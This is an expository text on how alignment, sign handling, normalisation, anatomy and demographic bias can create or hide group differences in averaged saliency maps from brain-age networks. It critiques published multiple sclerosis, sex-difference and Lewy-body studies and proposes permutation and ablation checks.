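Most published saliency figures are averages over many people, and many studies compare the averages of two groups, such as patients and healthy people or women and men. To do this, researchers align the individual maps, keep or drop the signs of the scores, normalise them, average the maps within each group, subtract one average from the other and test the difference for significance. Each step can create or remove a group difference, even if the network and the people stay the same.

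### Alignment

An average only makes sense if a given voxel covers the same tissue in everyone, which linear registration doesn't guarantee. For example, in a row of five voxels running from a ventricle into white matter, a saliency map might give 5 to the voxel at the ventricle's wall and 0 to the rest. The wall lies at voxel 2 in healthy people but at voxel 3 in patients, whose ventricles are larger.

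| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Voxel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy average | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient average | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | −5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |

The network responds to the ventricle's wall in the same way in both groups, even though the difference map has a blue band next to a red one. A reader might wrongly conclude from these bands that the network relies on different tissue in patients.

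Variation within a group also lowers the peak of its average map. If equal numbers of patients have the ventricle wall at voxels 2, 3, 4 and 5, their average score is 1.25 at each of these voxels, compared with a peak of 5 in the healthy group. The ventricles then seem to matter less in patients only because ventricle size varies more among them. Smoothing the maps reduces both errors but loses detail.

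Warping the finished maps nonlinearly to a template is a better remedy, but it changes volumes. If the software shrinks a 60 ml ventricle to the template's 30 ml, the scores per voxel stay roughly the same, so their sum halves. To compare sums, researchers therefore have to multiply each voxel's score by the local change in volume.

### Signs

Suppose a region scores +4 in half the people in a group and −4 in the rest. The signed mean is 0, so the region disappears from the group map. The mean of the absolute values is 4, so the region may look like one of the most important in the brain. If the researcher sets negative scores to 0, the mean is 2.

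If the region scores +4 in everyone in a second group, the group averages differ by 4 with signed scores, 0 with absolute values and 2 with positive scores only. The region lowers the predicted age of half the people in the first group and of nobody in the second, but comparing absolute values would miss this difference.

Taking absolute values can also turn noise into an apparent difference between groups. If a region's true score is 0 and the map adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the signed scores average to 0 over many people, but the absolute scores average 0.8. If the noise doubles, the absolute average doubles to 1.6. A group with noisier maps, perhaps because its members moved more in the scanner, will seem to have higher saliency almost everywhere.

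### Normalisation

Saliency maps vary in overall strength between people, and a few very strong maps can dominate an average. Researchers therefore often rescale each map before averaging. The following example shows average contributions in years for two groups, relative to the same baseline.

| Region | Group A | Group B | Share in group A | Share in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricles | 6 | 12 | 60% | 75% |
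| Hippocampus | 2 | 2 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Cortex | 2 | 2 | 20% | 12.5% |

The network predicts ages six years higher in group B, and the ventricles account for the whole difference. Converting the contributions to shares makes the hippocampus and cortex seem to matter less in group B, although each contributes the same number of years in both groups (2 years for the hippocampus).

Dividing each map by its maximum is worse in this case. The ventricles, the only region that differs between the groups, get a score of 1 in both, while the hippocampus falls from 0.33 to 0.17. The result of dividing by the 99th percentile depends on which tissue contains the voxels that set that percentile.

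Researchers can use shares to compare relative patterns, such as whether the ventricles dominate more in one group than in the other. To claim that a region matters less, they need the raw scores instead, or scores divided by the same constant for everybody, which changes the colour scale without affecting any comparison.

### When the average resembles nobody

If half the people in a group have a saliency score of 8 in the frontal lobe and 0 in the temporal lobe, and the other half have the reverse, the average map gives both lobes 4, a pattern that no individual has. If the frontal pattern occurs in 50% of healthy people and 75% of patients, the difference map shows a modest shift from temporal to frontal lobe. This shift reflects a complete change of pattern in a quarter of the patients, although it looks like a small change in all of them.

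Averaging maps over people lowers scores most for findings whose position varies between people, such as white-matter lesions. In their figure of the average map for lesion load, Siegel and colleagues included only the 1% of people with the most lesions, and still multiplied the average by four to make it visible. This is reasonable for an illustration, and they describe it openly, but the figure doesn't show what a typical person's map looks like.

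### How a difference map can show anatomy

Even with perfect alignment and raw scores, a group difference in saliency needn't mean that the network treats the groups differently. This is easiest to see in a linear model, where the baseline cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's average contribution from the other's:

difference in contribution = weight × (average volume in group B − average volume in group A)

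Suppose the ventricles have a weight of 0.5 years per millilitre and a baseline of 20 ml, and they average 32 ml in group A and 44 ml in group B. This gives the contributions of 6 and 12 years in the table above. The weight is the same for everyone, so the 6-year difference comes entirely from group B's larger ventricles. It explains why group B's brains looked older to the model, but it doesn't mean that the model uses the ventricles more in group B. In a neural network, the slope can also differ between people, and a difference map then mixes differences in ventricle size with differences in slope.

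The contributions in a person's map add up to the difference between that person's predicted age and the baseline's. Two groups with different average predicted ages must therefore have different average maps, whether the predictions differ because of disease or because one group is older.

Groups can also differ in head size and in the scanners used to image them. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, measured how much of this information a scan contains. They used a separate model to split each scan into an image that keeps the anatomy but suppresses scanner effects, and a list of numbers that mainly describes the contrast. They then trained networks to predict sex and race (Black or White) on three American datasets combined. The figures are balanced accuracies, for which guessing gives 0.50.

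| | Original scan | Anatomy only | Contrast only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Anatomy alone was about as informative as the whole scan. Contrast was less informative, and networks that used it often did no better than chance on a dataset they had not trained on. Separating anatomy from contrast didn't work perfectly, because the anatomy images still contained some information about the scanner. But the result makes it likely that a saliency method that partly redraws the scan will produce different average maps for men and women, whatever the network has learned. Correcting for the scanner alone won't prevent this.

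### Groups for which the network is less accurate

Accuracy is another source of group differences. In *Analysing race and sex bias in brain age prediction*, Piçarra and Glocker (2023) trained a ResNet-34 on 1,215 scans from two datasets, Cam-CAN and IXI, and tested it on 42,786 people from UK Biobank. Almost everyone in the test group was White, so the researchers also sampled 126 people from each of six subgroups (Black, White and Asian men and women). They repeated the sampling ten times to estimate the uncertainty.

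Errors differed significantly between Black and White participants (p = 0.022), between Black and Asian participants (p = 0.013) and between women and men (p = 0.008), but not between White and Asian participants. Black men had the largest errors. The average differences between ethnic groups were one to two years.

Piçarra and Glocker suggest that the groups with larger errors were under-represented in training. This is plausible for race, because only 14 of the 563 people in IXI were Black and Cam-CAN doesn't record race. It is less convincing for sex, since the training data contained 582 men and 643 women. The equal samples still differed in age. White men tended to be younger than White women, for instance, while Black men tended to be older than Black women.

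The study compared the values in the network's second-to-last layer between subgroups, after reducing them to a few components. It did not include saliency maps. Of the three components that separated age groups best, two differed between women and men, and five of the nine comparisons between racial groups were significant. The network's internal values therefore differ between subgroups before a saliency method adds its own errors.

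Prediction accuracy can affect a contribution map. Suppose two groups of 75-year-olds have aged equally, but only one is well represented in the network's training data. The network predicts 73 for that group and 68 for the other, because its predictions shift towards the average age when a scan is unusual. With a baseline of 60, the contributions add up to 13 years in the first group and 8 in the second. The second group's map is weaker overall, and a reader could mistake this for healthier ageing.

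### Multiple sclerosis: opposite results from the same network

Siegel and colleagues provide the most striking example of an unreliable group comparison. They compared 142 people with multiple sclerosis from UK Biobank with healthy controls matched for sex, age, education, household income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic ancestry. A ResNet-50 trained on FLAIR scans of 26,686 healthy people predicted the age of everyone in both groups, and the team computed a map for each prediction with each method.

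They kept only the positive scores, smoothed the maps and divided each map by its 99th percentile. At every voxel, they tested whether the score depended on diagnosis after adjusting for age and sex. They shuffled the diagnoses 200 times to find out how large a difference could arise by chance, and displayed only voxels that passed a 5% threshold corrected for the number of tests.

| Methods | Ventricles in patients, compared with controls |
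|---|---|
| LRP, excitation backpropagation, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation | More important |
| SmoothGrad, DeepLift, input times gradient | Less important |

(Excitation backpropagation is equivalent to LRP with the z-plus rule in every layer.) The maps in the top row suggest that the network treated the patients' enlarged ventricles as a sign of old age. The maps in the bottom row suggest that it had learned to discount enlargement caused by disease, perhaps because some people in the training set had undiagnosed multiple sclerosis.

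Several simple explanations don't account for the conflict. The pattern recurred in a second network with different starting weights and a different order of training scans. It also changed little when the team used absolute values or adjusted for predicted age and the brain-age gap.

Siegel and colleagues regard the two accounts as mutually exclusive. They are, but the maps may conflict partly because sensitivity differs from contribution. In the earlier example, the ventricles stop adding to the network's predicted age at 40 ml. For a control with 32 ml, the gradient is 0.5 and the contribution is 6 years relative to a baseline of 20 ml. For a patient with 44 ml, the gradient is 0 and the contribution is 10 years relative to the same baseline. The prediction is less sensitive to ventricle volume in the patient, but the ventricles contribute more to it, and both findings are correct.

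DeepLift doesn't fit this explanation, because it is a contribution method but its results agreed with SmoothGrad's. Its baseline may be part of the reason. The methods description mentions only an average T1 scan as the baseline, but this network was trained on FLAIR. If the team used the T1 average here too, DeepLift's scores partly reflect the difference between the two types of scan.

Normalisation could also have contributed. If a method gives high scores to the patients' lesions, those scores raise the 99th percentile and lower the scaled scores of the ventricles, as in the example with shares. This is a realistic possibility for SmoothGrad, which was the best method at locating lesions when the network had to predict lesion load. Comparing the unscaled maps would be a simple check.

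LRP's result is probably less trustworthy than SmoothGrad's, because LRP maps often marked the ventricles when the network was predicting something else, and larger ventricles have more edge for such a bias to highlight. That doesn't confirm SmoothGrad's result, because the tests on brain measurements didn't cover differences between groups.

### A second comparison, with a different scanner for the patients

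*Analysis and visualization of the effect of multiple sclerosis* applied SmoothGrad to a network trained on T1 scans. The average brain-age gap was 6.98 years in 195 patients and 0.23 years in healthy people from the test set. The researchers warped each map to a template, rescaled it to 0 to 255 and scored 102 regions. After correcting for the number of regions, they found significant differences in the scores for several parts of the ventricles and the right insula.

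All the patients were scanned on 3-tesla General Electric scanners, which none of the five healthy datasets used, so any effect of the scanner on the maps would look like an effect of the disease. The patients were also 20 to 60 years old, whereas the healthy datasets covered ages 19 to 89, and the researchers describe no matching or adjustment for age in the regional tests. Rescaling every map to the same range adds the problem described above.

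They also found that the salient regions in the patients' average map overlapped most with those of the oldest healthy group, and took this as a sign of accelerated neurodegeneration. But the maps could resemble each other just because both groups have large ventricles. Among the patients, the brain-age gap also correlated at −0.72 with the share of the skull's volume that brain tissue fills, which is more persuasive evidence because it doesn't depend on the maps.

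### Sex differences

Three studies with different designs compared maps by sex. In *Reproducibility of Brain Age Saliencies Across Deep Neural Network Architectures*, Kim, Imms and colleagues (2023) used T1 scans of 5,851 healthy people aged 22 to 95. They trained one convolutional architecture separately on men and women and another on both together. With both architectures, predictions for men relied more on the right lateral temporal lobe and the superior frontal gyrus, while predictions for women relied more on the occipital regions and the medial parietal lobe.

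With separate networks for men and women, a difference between the maps could come from the training run instead of the people. A single network for both sexes avoids that problem. The two designs agree, so the sex difference is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. It could still come from anatomy, because both designs used the same brains. The work is a conference abstract and gives no effect sizes. Kim and colleagues call for new statistical models for comparing saliency maps.

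In *Studying the Effects of Sex-related Differences on Brain Age Prediction*, Dibaji, Gianchandani and colleagues (2023) trained three networks on each of two datasets, one on women, one on men and one on both. They averaged each of the six networks' Grad-CAM maps over the same 60 women, so differences between the averaged maps can't come from differences between the people.

| Training data | Error in women, trained on women | Trained on men | Trained on both |
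|---|---|---|---|
| CC359 (multiple scanners) | 11.7 years | 11.9 years | 9.9 years |
| Cam-CAN (one scanner) | 8.8 years | 7.8 years | 7.7 years |

The maps differed far more than the errors did. The network trained on women from CC359 emphasised areas outside the brain, while the one trained on men from the same dataset emphasised nearly the whole brain. Dibaji and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different features depending on the sex of the people they were trained on.

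That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers trained only one network per condition. Maps from networks that differ only in their seed often agree poorly, so two networks trained on the same women might have differed just as much. The training sets were also small, the errors were large, and Grad-CAM is a poor method for locating features in brain scans. The researchers acknowledge the small samples and coarse maps, and add that simple averaging can lose detail and depends on good alignment.

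*Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* compared 313 men and 395 women using maps from a functional MRI network. The network's average error was similar for men (7.23 years) and women (7.35 years). A one-sided test at each voxel found higher saliency in women in the precuneus, inferior parietal lobule and a few other regions. The opposite test found no region with higher saliency in men. The researchers suggest that connections between these regions and the hippocampus are more sensitive to age in women.

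The one-sided pattern may be an artifact of dividing every map by its own maximum. Suppose the raw scores of three regions are 10, 4 and 4 in men and 8, 4 and 4 in women. After division, they are 1, 0.4 and 0.4 in men and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in women. Two regions now score higher in women and none scores higher in men, although the only difference in the raw scores was a higher peak in men. Comparing the raw maps would show whether this happened here.

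Age could also contribute to the differences between men's and women's maps. The study reports that the maps changed slightly from one decade of age to the next, and it describes no adjustment for age in this comparison. Running a one-sided test in each direction at 5% doubles the overall chance of a false positive to about 10%.

### Lewy bodies and Alzheimer's disease

*Deep learning‐based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co‐pathology accelerates brain aging* (2026) is more careful about what a difference map can show. Lewy bodies are clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein that occur in Parkinson's disease and in many people with Alzheimer's. The researchers used spinal fluid tests to divide 803 people with cognitive impairment into four groups.

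| Disease markers | People | Average age | With dementia | Average brain-age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's and Lewy bodies | 166 | 74.3 | 52% | 6.6 years |
| Alzheimer's only | 396 | 73.5 | 41% | 4.3 years |
| Lewy bodies only | 46 | 73.8 | 13% | 2.0 years |
| Neither | 195 | 72.0 | 9% | 1.8 years |

Subtracting one group's average gradient map from the other's showed that the group with both diseases had higher saliency than the group with Alzheimer's alone near the basal forebrain, in parts of the medial temporal lobe and in a few other regions.

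The researchers call these maps hypothesis-generating and base their claims about tissue loss on measured volumes. In the medial temporal lobe, people with both diseases lost 0.12 cm³ more grey matter per year than those with Alzheimer's alone, after adjustment for age, sex, cognitive status and other factors. They used the map, along with earlier research, only to choose which regions to measure, so this finding would stand even if every saliency map were wrong.

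The June 2025 preprint of *Deep learning‐based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co‐pathology accelerates brain aging* described the same kind of difference map as clear evidence of "intensified atrophy" in the hippocampus and nearby regions. The 2026 version instead refers to heightened saliency, which is accurate.

Some map differences could still have other causes. The group with both diseases had more people with dementia, so the subtraction may partly compare later with earlier stages of illness. The hippocampus was also about 16% smaller in that group than in the group with neither disease, and linear registration doesn't remove such differences. The team repeated the analysis with SmoothGrad and found a consistent pattern, but SmoothGrad averages the same gradients, so this mainly shows that noise wasn't responsible.

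### Matching on age and on predicted age

If a 45-year-old patient has a predicted age of 52, researchers who want to know where the extra seven years come from should compare the patient with a healthy 45-year-old whose predicted age is 45. To learn whether the network uses different regions to arrive at 52, they should instead choose a healthy 52-year-old whose predicted age is 52. Researchers often want to answer the second question but match only on actual age.

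Matching patients and controls on both ages at once requires patients without a raised gap or controls with one, and such people are not typical of their group. Making the two comparisons separately is usually better. Regression can adjust for both ages without discarding anyone, but it assumes that saliency changes with age in a simple way, often linearly. Head size and scanner also belong in the matching or adjustment. If all the patients were scanned on one scanner and all the controls on others, no adjustment can separate the effect of the scanner from that of the disease.

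### Permuting the group labels

With 1.5 million voxels in the brain, an uncorrected 5% threshold would mark about 75,000 of them even if the groups didn't differ. A permutation test sets a threshold that accounts for the number of voxels. The researcher shuffles the labels "patient" and "control", recomputes the difference map and records its largest value, then repeats this many times. A difference in the original map is significant if it exceeds the largest value in 95% of the shuffled maps. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, which is low enough for a 5% threshold.

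The shuffling has to follow the study design. In a matched study, labels should swap only within pairs. If each person has several scans, as in ADNI, all of that person's scans must share a label, or the test will treat each scan as a separate person.

A significant result means that the groups' maps differ by more than chance, but not that the network treats the groups differently. Larger ventricles in one group are enough to produce a significant result. Computing the same group difference with maps from an untrained network shows how much of it comes from the scans and the saliency method alone.

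### Seeds, methods and the spread between people

A permutation test over people also treats the network as fixed. If a ventricle difference is positive in three training runs and negative in two, adding patients won't resolve the conflict. Researchers therefore need to repeat the comparison in several networks and report how many agree on the direction alongside the p-value. Repeating it with different saliency methods is useful only if the methods work in different ways. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad will usually agree, but SmoothGrad may disagree with a contribution method that uses a well-chosen baseline.

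Readers also need to know how much people vary within a group. If a region's average score is 1 point higher in patients and the standard deviation is 4 in both groups, the difference is highly significant with 1,000 people per group (t = 5.6). Yet a randomly chosen patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen control only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A plot of individual scores for the main regions shows this overlap, and so do a few individual maps if the researcher selects them at random.

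### Ablation within each group

To test a group difference directly, researchers can replace the region in both groups and compare the changes in predicted age. In the linear example, shrinking the ventricles to 20 ml removes 12 ml in group A and 24 ml in group B, which lowers the predicted age by 6 years and 12 years respectively. The effect is half a year per millilitre in both groups, so the larger change in group B reflects its larger ventricles rather than a greater reliance on them by the model. Reporting both the total change and the change per millilitre separates a difference in anatomy from a difference in how the model responds to it.

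Kim and colleagues came closest to such a test. They simulated changes in brain shape and report that the maps correctly marked regions that change with age, but don't say whether they checked men and women separately.

For multiple sclerosis, researchers could warp each patient's ventricles to the size of the matched control's and run the scan through the network again. If the predicted age falls by several years, the enlargement was raising the prediction, as the LRP maps suggest. If it hardly changes, either the prediction depends little on ventricle size, or the network's response levels off at a size smaller than the control's. Shrinking the ventricles further, in small steps, would distinguish these possibilities.
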